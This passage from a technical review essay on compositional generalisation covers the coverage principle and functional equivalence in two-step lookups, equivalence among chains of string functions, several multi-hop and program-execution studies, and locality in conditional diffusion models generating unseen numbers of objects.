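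In the experiments, the symbols are meaningless tokens, and f₁ and f₂ are tables filled with random tokens, so no entry can be predicted from another. The only regularity is that many different pairs lead to the same intermediate result. For example, if Anna's boss and Tom's mother are the same person, any question about Anna's boss has the same answer as that question about Tom's mother.

### Substituting one fragment for another

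Suppose that Ravi's neighbour is Maria too, and that the training set contains four questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Anna, boss, birthplace | Oslo |
| Tom, mother, birthplace | Oslo |
| Tom, mother, car | Volvo |
| Ravi, neighbour, pet | parrot |

"Anna, boss" and "Tom, mother" give the same answer when followed by "birthplace", the only context they share, so a learner can guess that they are interchangeable. If so, the answer to the unseen question "Anna, boss, car" is Volvo, the known answer to "Tom, mother, car".

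This does not work for "Ravi, neighbour, birthplace". The correct answer is Oslo, and both necessary lookups occur in training, one in the question about the pet and the other in the questions about birthplaces. But "Ravi, neighbour" occurs only with "pet", and no other pair occurs with "pet", so nothing in the data connects Ravi's neighbour with Anna's boss or Tom's mother.

Adding the example "Ravi, neighbour, car" with the answer "Volvo" would connect them. It would also make "Anna, boss, pet" answerable in two substitutions, from "Anna, boss" to "Tom, mother" and then to "Ravi, neighbour", even though Anna's boss and Ravi's neighbour would still share no context.

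Chang and colleagues turn this reasoning into three definitions. Two fragments that occupy the same positions are functionally k-equivalent if they meet two conditions:

- The training data contain at least k different contexts in which both fragments occur.
- The fragments give the same answer in every context they share.

A context is the rest of the input. "Anna, boss" and "Tom, mother" are functionally 1-equivalent in the four-question training set. If both also occurred with "age" and gave the same answer, they would be 2-equivalent. A single shared context with different answers would rule out equivalence for every k. (Pruthi and colleagues use a related idea, composition equivalence, for whole sequences of functions.)

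The substitution graph has a node for every possible input, whether or not it occurs in training. Two inputs are linked if replacing a fragment of one with a k-equivalent fragment produces the other. The k-coverage of a training set consists of the training inputs and every input connected to at least one of them by a path of links. In the example with four questions, the 1-coverage contains those four and "Anna, boss, car", while the 2-coverage contains only the four.

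Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalisation through such substitutions, so by definition it cannot reach beyond coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), the first version of their paper, presents this limit as a general principle for learners that rely on pattern matching. Coverage depends on the training examples, not the model, so one can compute it before training. Experiments are needed to test whether coverage predicts what real models get right.

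### Accuracy and the number of shared contexts

The main experiments used 50 tokens, which gives each table 2,500 entries. Chang and colleagues used a random 70% of the entries in each table for training. About 61,000 three-token inputs need only these entries, and each training set was a random sample of those inputs. The models were transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, trained from random parameters. There were two test sets of 2,000 inputs each, one with unseen combinations of familiar lookups and one with inputs that needed at least one lookup absent from training.

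Accuracy on test inputs that combined familiar lookups stayed low until the training set reached about 20,000 examples, then rose sharply to nearly 100%. The 1-coverage already included all of these inputs at 5,000 examples, which suggests that one shared context was not enough for the model to infer them.

To examine this difference, Chang and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 examples for 50,000 passes. They sorted the test inputs by the highest k at which each was still covered. Accuracy rose strongly with k. The model learned early to answer inputs with many supporting contexts. Its accuracy on inputs with few supporting contexts improved late, even after very long training. On inputs that needed an absent lookup, accuracy stayed at about 1 in 50, the rate for random guessing, however long training ran.

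The absent entries are random, so no learner could do better than guess, and that last result reveals no weakness in transformers. The differences among covered inputs are more informative, because k predicts which ones the model is likely to get right, even though they all combine familiar lookups and a conventional test would not distinguish them.

Agreement in a single shared context is weak evidence that two pairs are interchangeable. Two randomly chosen pairs have a 1 in 50 chance of leading to the same intermediate result. If they lead to different results, they still have a 1 in 50 chance of giving the same answer in any one context. So when two pairs agree in their only shared context, the probability that they are interchangeable is only about 50%. If they agree in two contexts, it is about 98%.

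The number of shared contexts also grows faster than the training set, because both pairs have to occur with the same third token. Two interchangeable pairs share about one such token on average with 10,000 examples, and almost four with 20,000. This helps explain why accuracy rises so sharply.

The models' internal vectors show a similar pattern. Chang and colleagues measured how much more alike the vectors were for inputs with the same intermediate result than for inputs with different ones, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. According to their conference poster, the difference at the best layer and position was 0.28 for covered inputs with k below 3, 0.43 for k = 3 and 0.50 for higher k. For inputs outside coverage, it was zero.

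These clusters affect the model's answers. When the researchers replaced a vector in a cluster with one from an input with a different intermediate result, the answer tended to change to match the new result. The clusters can be hard to find with the logit lens, a common tool for translating internal vectors into the model's vocabulary. Training only on complete questions doesn't push the model to represent Maria with a vector that resembles the one for the word "Maria". The vectors matched the vocabulary in a variant where both steps used the same table and training also included single lookups.

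### Why rare combinations behave like absent ones

If a pair of tokens occurs in training with only one other token, it shares at most one context with any other pair, so at most one context can support substituting another pair for it. Repeating the example a thousand times does not change this, because the definition counts distinct contexts.

For this reason, Chang and colleagues treat rare combinations as effectively outside coverage. They suggest this helps explain why language models do poorly on uncommon facts. Their training sets sampled all permitted combinations with equal probability, so they did not test this directly.

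If they are right, finding the same pair in new contexts will help more than giving more weight to a rare example. Bogin and colleagues used a similar method for programs, selecting training examples to cover a variety of local structures.

### How much data two steps require

Chang and colleagues prove how large a training set has to be before k-coverage includes every unseen combination of familiar lookups. For a two-step task with n tokens, where n is large, the necessary number of examples grows roughly as

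N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

The exponent is 2 for k = 1, 2.25 for k = 2 and 2.33 for k = 3, and it approaches 2.5 as k increases. The formula leaves out factors that grow only with the logarithm of n.

In the proof, all the pairs that lead to one intermediate result form a group, such as all the ways of referring to Maria. Two pairs in a group are linked if they share at least k contexts in training. If the links connect the whole group, any pair in it can replace any other through a chain of substitutions. The question is how much data it takes to connect every group.

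Let p = N/n³ be the chance that a particular input is in the training set. Two pairs both occur with a given third token with probability p², so they share about np² of the n possible contexts. When this number is small, the chance that they share at least k is about (np²)^k / k!. Each group has about n pairs. By a known result on random graphs, it becomes connected once each pair has about ln n links on average:

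n × (np²)^k / k! ≈ ln n

Solving for p and multiplying by n³ gives the formula for N, though the logarithmic factor is slightly different when k = 1. When k is at least 2, Chang and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly tight, meaning that on some two-step tasks a slightly smaller training set will almost certainly leave some combinations uncovered.

To compare this with real models, they looked for the smallest training set that led to 99% test accuracy within 100 passes through the data after training accuracy reached 99%. They repeated this for 50 to 200 tokens and fitted an exponent to the growth in training set size. On the two-step task, the exponent was 2.13 for a model with 68 million parameters, 2.26 for one with 96 million and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion. It was 2.00 for Mamba, a network that replaces attention with a running summary of the input. With an exponent of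 2.26, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the data needed by 4.8, while the number of possible inputs grows eightfold.

Making the model about twenty times larger therefore did not slow the growth in the data requirement. The exact agreement with the theory is only limited support for it, because the theorem allows any exponent from 2 to 2.5, depending on k, and does not predict which k a model needs. The researchers also confirmed only that training sets 25% smaller were too small. Over a fourfold range of token numbers, this uncertainty alone could shift an exponent by about 0.2. For Mamba, they used at most 100 tokens, because training became unstable with more.

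The theorem covers only the two-step task, but Chang and colleagues also measured the exponent for two others. For three lookups in a row, it ranged from 2.50 to 2.61. For a task where two separate lookups feed into a third, it fell from 2.47 in the smallest model to 2.17 in the largest, so the claim that model size makes no difference is less certain for that task.

### When one symbol affects the answer twice

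Substitution depends on an intermediate result that contains everything the second step needs from the first two symbols. Suppose someone asks how Anna should greet her boss and how Tom should greet his mother. Both people are Maria, but "Good morning" suits one case and "Hi, Mum" the other. The relationship determines who the person is and also directly affects the greeting:

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₂, x₃)

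Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity, because x₂ affects the answer through two paths. "Anna, boss" is no longer interchangeable with "Tom, mother", but it is interchangeable with "Lena, boss" if Maria is Lena's boss too.

This leaves far fewer substitutions. With 50 tokens, a pair shares its intermediate result with about 50 other pairs on average, but only about one of those also has the same second token. Accordingly, Chang and colleagues found that a training set of the same size covered a smaller share of the test inputs than in the ordinary two-step task.

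Models failed to reach full accuracy on this task even with 50,000 training examples, most of the roughly 61,000 possible inputs. Scaling the model to 1.5 billion parameters did not help noticeably, and Mamba failed in the same way. After 36,000 passes through the data, one model reached 96%. Its vectors clustered somewhat by the combination of intermediate result and second token (a score of 0.18), but still not by intermediate result alone (0.01). In the example, this means the model represented Maria as a boss separately from Maria as a mother.

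Chang and colleagues call path ambiguity a structural barrier, but representing Maria separately as a boss and as a mother is not necessarily a mistake. The second table has its own entries for each relationship, so one could give Maria a different name in each role and relabel the table to match without changing any answer. So the answers alone cannot show that the boss and the mother are the same person, and a different architecture would not supply that information.

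In another experiment, the models learned to write the intermediate results before the final answer, a simple form of chain of thought. For three lookups in a row, this lowered the data exponent from 2.58 to 1.76. The exponents for two, three and five lookups became nearly the same, probably because the model had to perform only one lookup at a time.

It also improved accuracy on the task with path ambiguity, but models still did worse than on the ordinary two-step task under the same conditions. The vectors still depended partly on the second token. After writing "Maria", a model can ignore "Anna" but still needs "boss". Chang and colleagues suggest that the data give too little evidence of this, because different pairs that lead to Maria reliably give the same answers only if they share a second token. They also suggest, but did not test, that path ambiguity contributes to language models'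 planning errors.

### Generalisation without substitution

Coverage limits only what a model can do by pattern matching. Chang and colleagues list two other ways to generalise, but their random tables rule out both.

The first relies on a general property of a function. If a learner learns that the order of two inputs never matters, as in addition, it can infer the answer for "b, a" from the answer for "a, b" without any evidence from substitutions. Some models trained on "B is a parent of A" have failed to infer "A is a child of B", an error known as the reversal curse. Chang and colleagues argue that substitution cannot produce this inference unless the training data show that the two forms are equivalent. A learner can also make the inference if it has learned that the two relations are inverses.

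The second relies on using the same operation at different steps. The two-step task has separate tables, so an entry in one gives no information about the other. But a real fact such as "Maria's birthplace is Oslo" can answer a question on its own and also serve as the second step in finding where Anna's boss, Maria, was born. A model that applied the same lookup at both steps could combine facts it had only seen separately.

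Standard transformers often fail to combine facts they have learned individually. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small GPT-2-style model on 40,000 artificial facts. It learned every fact individually, but only 95% of the facts could appear in two-step training questions. The model could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in two-step questions during training, even when the first had not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance.

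Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the layers split the work. The lower layers find the intermediate result, and the upper layers use it for the second lookup. When a fact appears on its own, the lower layers can find the answer and the upper layers only need to pass it on, so the upper layers never learn to look that fact up. To fix this, the researchers made the top four layers share parameters with the bottom four, so that both lookups used the same parameters. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was new to two-step questions, and to 84% when both facts were. On questions in ordinary language, based on real facts, accuracy was 79% and 66% respectively.

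*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) also finds that transformers that reuse their layers can combine facts that were never combined in training. Repeating the layers more times at test time let these models follow longer chains of facts than those in training, although too many repetitions made their answers worse.

Another option is to keep the standard architecture and change the data. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tried this with biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of the people, they added descriptions that combined two facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. With the best mixture of formats, the model correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about people in this group who had been left out of the final question-answering training. For people who appeared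 only in single-fact biographies, it correctly answered only 1–2% of two-step questions in all nine formats. In six of those formats, the model answered 75–97% of single-fact questions about these people correctly, so missing knowledge does not explain the failure there. In the other three, it answered only 37–48% correctly. Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see people in combined contexts before it can reason about them in this way.

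A later experiment shows that this is not always necessary. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained a standard GPT-2-like model on artificial facts about 200 entities. In addition to the usual training data, they presented each fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moved the fact to the position it would occupy as the second step of a question. The model learned to answer two-step questions about facts that had never appeared in one, and eventually got them all right. Without the placeholder examples, its accuracy on these questions stayed near zero.

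Position alone was not enough, since the method failed when only the facts missing from two-step questions appeared in the new format, and when training contained no two-step questions. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format links the isolated facts to those the model has already learned to combine. With a larger set of 2,000 entities, each with only 20 of 200 possible relations, the model generalised more slowly and had not reached full accuracy when training ended.

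## Chains of functions: what counts as an unseen combination

In the two-step lookups, every input went through the same two tables and only the symbols changed. A computer program can also apply familiar operations in a new order. Pruthi and colleagues tested whether transformers can handle this by giving them a string of letters and a list of functions to apply in order. For "filter, shift" and the string "guitar", filter keeps only the vowels, which leaves "uia", and shift moves each letter one place along the alphabet, so the answer is "vjb". For "shift, filter", shift turns "guitar" into "hvjubs", and filter keeps the only vowel, so the answer is "u".

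There are four other functions:

- Sort puts the letters in alphabetical order.
- Mode returns the most frequent letter, or the alphabetically first one if several tie.
- Concatenate adds a second string to the end of the first.
- Union returns the distinct letters of two strings in order of appearance.

A sequence uses each function at most once, so there are 30 sequences of two functions and 720 of six. In the basic experiment, a random 80% of the sequences of a given length went into training and the rest into the test.

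The experiments used two kinds of model. A direct model learns only from final outputs, such as "vjb". A step-by-step model also learns to write the output of each function along the way, here "uia". Both were small transformers with three layers, trained from random parameters on 100,000 examples. They answered 90–100% of questions correctly when the string was new but the sequence of functions had appeared in training.

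### Different sequences, same function

Sorting a string does not change which letter is most frequent, and sorting a single letter does nothing, so "sort, mode" and "mode, sort" give the same answer for every string. If only "mode, sort" occurs in training, "sort, mode" is an unseen sequence of names, but the model has already learned the function that the sequence computes. The model can answer correctly by ignoring the order of the names, without having learned what either function does on its own.

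Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences composition-equivalent if they compute the same overall function. This differs from the functional equivalence in the previous section, which relates fragments of an input. Some sequences are equivalent only on certain strings. For "banana", both "filter, mode, sort" and "mode, sort, filter" give "a". For "pepper", "filter, mode, sort" gives "e", but "mode, sort, filter" gives an empty string because the most frequent letter, "p", is not a vowel.

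As a control, Pruthi and colleagues replaced the string functions with six random letter substitutions. Each substitution uses a fixed table that changes every letter to a different one and never maps two letters to the same one. Different sequences of these substitutions almost never compute the same function, and a check on 1,000 random strings found no duplicates.

On these substitutions, direct models got 0% of the new sequences right at every length from two to six, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect. A larger, twelve-layer network showed a similar pattern.

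The direct models' accuracy also rose to nearly 100% when the experimenters padded the sequences with an identity function, which leaves a string unchanged. Six substitutions and one identity can be arranged in 5,040 orders, but these compute only about 720 different functions, because the identity can go in any of seven places without affecting the result. A random 80% of the orders will include an equivalent of practically every test sequence. In a more detailed experiment, the models had to be trained on four or five of the seven equivalent orders before they could handle the others.

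### Why the direct models scored zero

The training data contain enough information to work out a missing pair of substitutions. If "F, G" is missing but "F, H", "K, H" and "K, G" are present, one can find what "F, G" does to a letter by applying "F, H" to it, finding the letter that "K, H" turns into the same result, and applying "K, G" to that letter. Netanyahu and colleagues' formula for the missing block of a table is the same calculation. Chang and colleagues' transformers learned similar substitutions without intermediate steps, and neither study tests what accounts for the difference.

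Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, suggest one reason for the difficulty. A direct model has to apply the whole chain in a single pass through its layers. If it applies F in an early layer and G in a later one, it can compute "F, G", but to compute "G, F" it needs a second copy of at least one function in another layer. Zhang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why a model could not use some facts as the second step of a question. Ramesh and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer per function can handle new sequences in a single pass. In their experiments, training did not produce such a solution, even when the training data covered 500 of the 625 possible pairs of substitutions.

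### Controlling how much the training and test sets share

The equivalences among the string functions are too irregular to list by hand, so Pruthi and colleagues ran every sequence on 1,000 random strings and linked two sequences if their outputs matched on at least 1% of the strings. They treated each connected group as one equivalence class. They could then control how many test sequences had an equivalent in training by assigning whole classes to either training or test and then swapping some members.

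| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy of direct models |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

These are results for sequences of six functions. A pretrained language model, Gemma 3-1B, showed the same effect after further training on the task.

When half of the test sequences had an equivalent in training, the models got only a tenth of them right. Some classes have just a few members, and some equivalences hold for only a fraction of strings, so an equivalent seen in training often helps little. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that shared equivalences are necessary but not sufficient for direct models to succeed.

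The results also depend on how often two sequences must agree to count as equivalent. The next table shows the results as this threshold rises from 1%.

| Required agreement | Accuracy with no shared equivalences | Accuracy with all equivalences shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

At a threshold of 95%, two sequences that agree on 90% of strings count as unrelated, so one can be in the training set and the other in the test set. The test set then seems to contain only new functions, and a direct model still gets 84% right. An experimenter who removed only near-exact duplicates would conclude that direct models generalise well.

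The 1% threshold has its own weakness, because it groups the 720 sequences into just 14 classes that partly reflect how the sequences end. In one class, for example, most sequences end with "union, concatenate". Holding out that class also removes many examples of this ending from training, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from unfamiliar pairs of functions rather than unfamiliar overall functions. The experiment with random substitutions avoids this problem, because a random split was enough to produce 0%.

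### Functions in unfamiliar positions

Pruthi and colleagues use "module coverage" for how well the training data show each function in the positions and next to the neighbours it will have at test time. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions:

divergence = Σ (share in test) × ln(share in test / share in training)

The divergence is zero when the training and test shares are equal, and infinite when something in the test never occurs in training. The position-wise measure calculates the divergence for the functions at each position, then averages over positions. The pair-wise measure calculates it once, over all ordered pairs of adjacent functions.

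For example, suppose that sequences consist of sort, filter and shift in any order, and the training set has four of the six orders:

- sort, shift, filter
- filter, sort, shift
- filter, shift, sort
- shift, filter, sort

The test set has the other two, "sort, filter, shift" and "shift, sort, filter". In training, filter never comes directly after sort.

Sort and shift each come first in 1/4 of the training chains and 1/2 of the test chains. The divergence for this position is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 2, or about 0.69. The other two positions give the same result, so the position-wise measure is 0.69. The pair-wise measure is infinite because "sort, filter" makes up half of the adjacent pairs in the test but none in training.

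Moving "shift, sort, filter" into the training set adds the missing pair "sort, filter". It is now one of ten adjacent pairs in training, and the pair-wise measure falls to ln 5, or 1.61. But the position-wise measure rises from 0.69 to 1.61, because each function in the one remaining test sequence appears in the same position in only one of the five training sequences. A training set can therefore cover pairs better while matching the test's positions less closely. In sequences of only two functions, the pair is the whole sequence, so any unseen sequence makes the pair-wise measure infinite.

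Pruthi and colleagues varied position-wise coverage by making some functions more likely than others at each position in training and reversing this in the test. In the most extreme setting, they gave favoured functions 220 times the weight of the rest. Accuracy fell steadily as training and test diverged, for both direct and step-by-step models, and it fell faster with the string functions than with the substitutions. Step-by-step models that represented each position by its absolute number were more sensitive to this divergence than those that represented distances between positions.

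Skewed sampling also repeats some sequences, which in one experiment cut the number of distinct training sequences from 360 to 50. The researchers therefore compared these models with others trained on the same number of distinct sequences chosen at random. Coverage still mattered, although its effect was smaller for the string functions. Unfamiliar pairs reduced accuracy less in models trained on the substitutions, which stayed accurate until some test pairs were missing from training altogether.

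Coverage also helps explain errors on sequences of a different length. Step-by-step models trained on one length did well on similar lengths but often failed on others. The experimenters had padded shorter sequences with identity functions, so changing the length also changed which functions appeared at each position.

Equivalences can hide errors in step-by-step models too. With the string functions, these models sometimes wrote wrong intermediate outputs but a correct final answer. With the substitutions and no identity function, the final answer was right exactly as often as the whole chain. A test that marks only final answers can miss errors in the intermediate steps.

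### When covering each step is enough

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, give a reason why step-by-step learning should need far fewer sequences. They consider tasks made of T steps with D options for each, which allows D^T different tasks. With enough examples of each training task, an ideal learner that sees the intermediate results needs about

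D × ln(100 × D × T)

randomly chosen tasks, plus a few examples of each new task at test time. For five steps with ten options each, this is about 85 of 100,000 possible tasks.

With 85 random tasks, the chance of missing any of the 50 step-and-option combinations is below 1%. Such a learner needs to see each option at each step, but not every pair of neighbouring options.

The training tasks still have to be well chosen. Abedsoltan and colleagues show that a transformer trained on nearly all the tasks can fail on the rest if someone picks the training tasks to make it fail. Intermediate steps also helped in their experiments. In one, a hidden rule picked two of ten binary digits, and the model had to infer from examples whether those two digits differed in a new input. Transformers became nearly perfect on unseen rules with intermediate steps, but without them stayed only slightly above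 chance, however many rules they had trained on.

Ramesh and colleagues had already found that a function's position matters. In their main setup, each of five positions had its own set of functions. Step-by-step models trained on a few of these sequences handled almost all the others, but they failed when a function appeared in a position it had never occupied in training. Adding about a hundred sequences with displaced functions to the training data helped only partly.

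### A test on real programs

Pruthi and colleagues also looked for the effect of equivalence in LiveCodeBench, a collection of problems from programming websites. In the task they used, a model reads a program and an input and predicts the output. Many problems come with several correct solutions, which compute the same function in different ways.

One experiment used nine problems with six solutions each. Llama 3-8B, a language model from 2024, received further training on 100,000 examples. In separate runs, the training data covered none, five or all of the nine problems, with four of the six solutions for each problem covered. Programs for other problems made up the rest of the 100,000 examples.

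Accuracy on held-out solutions rose substantially over the original model's when the training data included other solutions to the same problems, but only slightly when it didn't. Replacing the function names with random strings made little difference, so the model was not simply associating names with answers. For one problem, "distanceTraveled", the model achieved more than trivial accuracy only after training on other solutions to it. For another, "minLength", it improved even without them, possibly because the training data contained a similar function under a different name.

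This experiment is harder to interpret than the synthetic ones. Solutions to the same problem may share lines of code as well as an overall function, and some used quite different libraries. The researchers could not control the length of the programs, the order of their operations or the coverage of their parts. They do not claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement. They also assume, based on the original model's performance, that Llama's original training did not include this kind of prediction task.

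### Which earlier results are in doubt

The work mainly casts doubt on reports that direct models generalise to new sequences of functions. Most such studies call a sequence unseen if it was absent from training, without checking whether a training sequence computes the same thing. Pruthi and colleagues argue that many of the positive results may therefore come from test design. They think this may also explain why, in a 2024 study by Xu and others, the success of direct models depended on the type of function.

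The overlap can be large. In a setup from Ramesh and colleagues, each of five positions holds either the identity or one of the same four substitutions, which allows 3,125 sequences. Removing identities does not change the result, so there are only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different functions, and more than half of the sequences duplicate another one. The models in this experiment wrote intermediate steps, and they also generalised when each position had its own functions, so the duplicates do not account for their success.

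Ramesh and colleagues reported that direct models fail on sequences of five substitutions, though with accuracy above zero. Pruthi and colleagues attribute that accuracy to the identity functions and to averaging over training and test sequences together. A model that had memorised 2,000 of the 3,125 sequences and got all the others wrong would score 64% on such an average.

But equivalence does not easily explain another of Ramesh and colleagues' results. They combined 25 letter substitutions with 25 permutations, which rearrange the letters of a string. A direct model trained on 250 of the 625 combinations could handle all 625. No two combinations give the same output on every string, because the letters that appear identify the substitution and their positions identify the permutation. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that this case is easier because the two functions change different aspects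 of the input.

Models trained only on final outputs have also succeeded on tasks whose parts are added together rather than chained. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built each task by adding several sets of network parameters, called modules, to form a new network, so each combination defined a different function. Ordinary networks were given a description of the modules involved and had to imitate functions they had not seen. When each task combined three of 16 modules, their predictions accounted for 95–100% of the variation in the correct outputs.

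This again required good coverage. Accuracy fell when a module was missing from training, when some modules never occurred together with the rest, or when a few modules were rare. Making a few modules especially common did not reduce accuracy. Redhardt and colleagues conclude that the problem is too few examples of some modules, not unequal frequencies as such.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) reports partial success with chains. The model had to infer from numbers which two of seven operations, such as "and" or "shift left", had been applied, and each training run omitted one of the 49 possible pairs. On four omitted pairs that Gray examined in detail, accuracy was 28–73% when the model was trained to write intermediate results and 6–33% when it was not. Different operations can give the same result for some numbers, which may have helped the model, but Gray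 did not measure this overlap.

Pruthi and colleagues claim that direct models fail on functionally new combinations. This claim is well supported for chains in which every function acts on the same letters, but less so for other kinds of combination. They limit their own conclusions mainly to sequences, and leave open how equivalence and coverage affect programs with a branching structure.

Not all newer studies use a functional definition. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) treats a chain of string functions as out-of-distribution if that exact chain was absent from training. By contrast, *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) removes functions that duplicate another or leave most strings unchanged, and keeps all reorderings of the same functions on one side of the split. It also gives the initial model all 441 ordered pairs of its 21 functions, so that longer test chains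 contain no unfamiliar pair.

### A training generator built to avoid gaps

If the set of possible steps is small enough, researchers can try to cover all of it. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* for MicroPy, a small programming language that can express any computation. They trained a transformer with 59.5 million parameters to run MicroPy programs one step at a time. Each step either looks something up, such as the value of a variable, or replaces an expression with a simpler one. The system deletes intermediate work once it has the result, so a long computation does not require an equally long input.

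Random programs rarely produce some of the situations in which these steps occur, so Xu and colleagues used two generators of training data. One samples whole programs at random. The other starts from a particular arrangement of unfinished function calls, variables and pending changes, then constructs a program that produces it. It keeps only the step from that program's run that has that arrangement.

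The trained model made no errors on 252 programs that the researchers wrote, including programs for binary addition, multiplication and logic puzzles. These programs ran for up to 7,552 steps, while the training programs ran for at most 128. The model had learned to carry out each kind of step correctly, and the longer programs mostly required more of these steps.

Xu and colleagues describe two failures that occurred without this coverage, when ablated versions of the generator under-sampled certain program shapes. In one version, every function had at least one argument, so an empty argument list never appeared in training. On a program that called a function without arguments, the model made seven errors in 3,544 steps, all around those calls, which was enough to make the program fail. The model had seen each symbol in the call, but never an argument list that opened and immediately closed.

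The other error occurred when the model had to combine two lists of pending changes into one with 52 entries, longer than any in its training data. It copied the first 107 symbols correctly, then wrote the name of the wrong object, and copied the remaining 200 or so correctly. The output was still a well-formed list, so a user could easily miss the error.

The full generator includes both shapes, and the model trained on it got the same steps right. The researchers could include them because they had designed the language and anticipated where gaps might occur. They trained only one model with the full generator and did not test it on shapes that the generator still leaves out.

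## Images: unseen combinations of objects and attributes

Photographs don't have a grammar as programming languages do, so researchers who study gaps in images mostly use artificial pictures, where they can control which objects and attributes occur together. A test picture may contain more objects than any training picture, each in its own region. Or it may show a single object whose colour and shape never occurred together in training, and these attributes affect the same pixels.

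### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in many small steps. To train one, researchers add noise to real pictures and have a network estimate the originals. The estimate gives the score, which is the direction in which to change each pixel to make the picture more probable:

score = (expected clean picture − noisy picture) / σ²

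Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For a pixel with a brightness of 0.9, an expected clean value of 0.5 and a σ of 0.2, the score is −10, so the next step darkens the pixel. In a conditional diffusion model, the score also depends on instructions, such as a caption or the locations where objects should appear.

A diffusion model that learned the score function of its training set perfectly would only reproduce the training images. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains why real models produce new ones. At each denoising step, the correction to a pixel depends mostly on nearby pixels, so different patches can develop towards different training images, producing a mosaic of training patches. A formula that assumes this and treats all positions alike predicted the outputs of simple convolutional networks with a median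 r² of 0.94–0.96 on four datasets.

Researchers disagree about what causes this locality. In 2025, Lukoianov and others attributed it to the statistics of the data. But according to *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026), models trained on the same dataset sometimes produce copies and sometimes new pictures, so the data cannot be the whole explanation.

### Why local corrections can cross a gap

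*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) extends the idea to models that take instructions, called conditions. A score is local in both pixels and conditions if the correction at each pixel depends only on certain other pixels, usually nearby, and on one or a few of the conditions.

Suppose the training pictures contain one to three objects, and someone asks for nine at well-separated places. A model with such a score would proceed as follows:

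1. It starts with noise everywhere. Around each requested place, the correction depends on the noise there and on the instruction "object here". Both also occurred in training, in pictures with a single object at that place.
2. The correction therefore moves each of the nine patches slightly towards an object. Patches without an instruction move towards empty background.
3. Every patch now resembles a slightly less noisy patch from training, so the next correction is also reliable.
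4. The steps repeat until the noise is gone. None of them depends on the total number of objects.

If the correction at each place depended on all nine instructions, the model would be working from a combination that never occurred in training.

Bradley proves that a score has this form exactly when the regions of the picture are independent of each other and each depends only on its own instruction:

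p(picture | instructions) = p × p(region 1 | instruction 1) × p(region 2 | instruction 2) × …

The score is the gradient of the logarithm of this probability, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Changing a pixel in region 2 affects only the term for region 2, so the score there depends only on that term. Noise added separately to each pixel does not link the regions, so the same holds at every step. Conversely, if the score in each region does not depend on the pixels or instructions of any other region, the logarithm must be a sum of separate terms, so the probability must be a product.

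Real scenes fit this only approximately, because objects hide each other and cast shadows. Bradley shows that weak links between regions cause only a small error, and that noise weakens these links further. A model could therefore determine the number and position of objects early, while the noise is strong, and generate the details later.

The scene with nine objects is outside the support of the training distribution, but each region with its instruction is inside it, much as Wiedemer and colleagues' theorem requires for components. Graph neural networks are also local, but they failed on larger graphs because those graphs contained new neighbourhoods, whereas a scene with nine well-spaced objects contains none.

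### More objects than in training

Bradley tested this on CLEVR, a generator of artificial scenes with simple solid objects, using 500,000 pictures for each number of objects. Three models had the same architecture and training pictures but received the objects' locations in different forms:

- A 16-by-16 grid marked the location of every object.
- The same kind of grid marked only one object, chosen at random, and left the others unmarked.
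- A list with ten slots gave the coordinates of every object, each in a random slot.

The table shows how many objects each model could generate in one picture. A model passed at a given number if at least half of its pictures contained that many objects and at least 90% were missing no more than two. It also had to pass at every smaller number.

| Model | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 | Trained on 1–5 |
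|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, every object marked | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grid, one object marked | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List of every object | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grid, one object marked, locality enforced | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| List of every object, locality enforced | not tested | 9 | not tested |

These limits are rough. The automatic counter went no higher than ten and included objects in the wrong places, which overstates the result for the model with one object marked. The limits of 6 and 9 for the list models also do not meet the standard, because only 40% and 43% of those pictures, respectively, contained enough objects.

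Even so, the first three models clearly differed. When every object was marked on the grid, a model trained on at most three objects drew exactly seven in 79% of the pictures where Bradley asked for seven. The model that used the list had the same information in a more precise form, but it could not generalize beyond three objects. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) also links success on new combinations to complete instructions during training, but complete instructions were evidently not enough for the model that used the list.

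To measure locality, Bradley removed one instruction at a time and recorded how much the correction changed at each requested place. In the model that reached seven objects, the correction at each place depended almost only on that place's own instruction when the noise was strong. In the two failing models, corrections depended on distant instructions or on none. The list model's corrections also depended on distant pixels. Across a wider set of models, each measured at three stages of training, those that used the instructions more locally tended to generate more objects beyond the training maximum.

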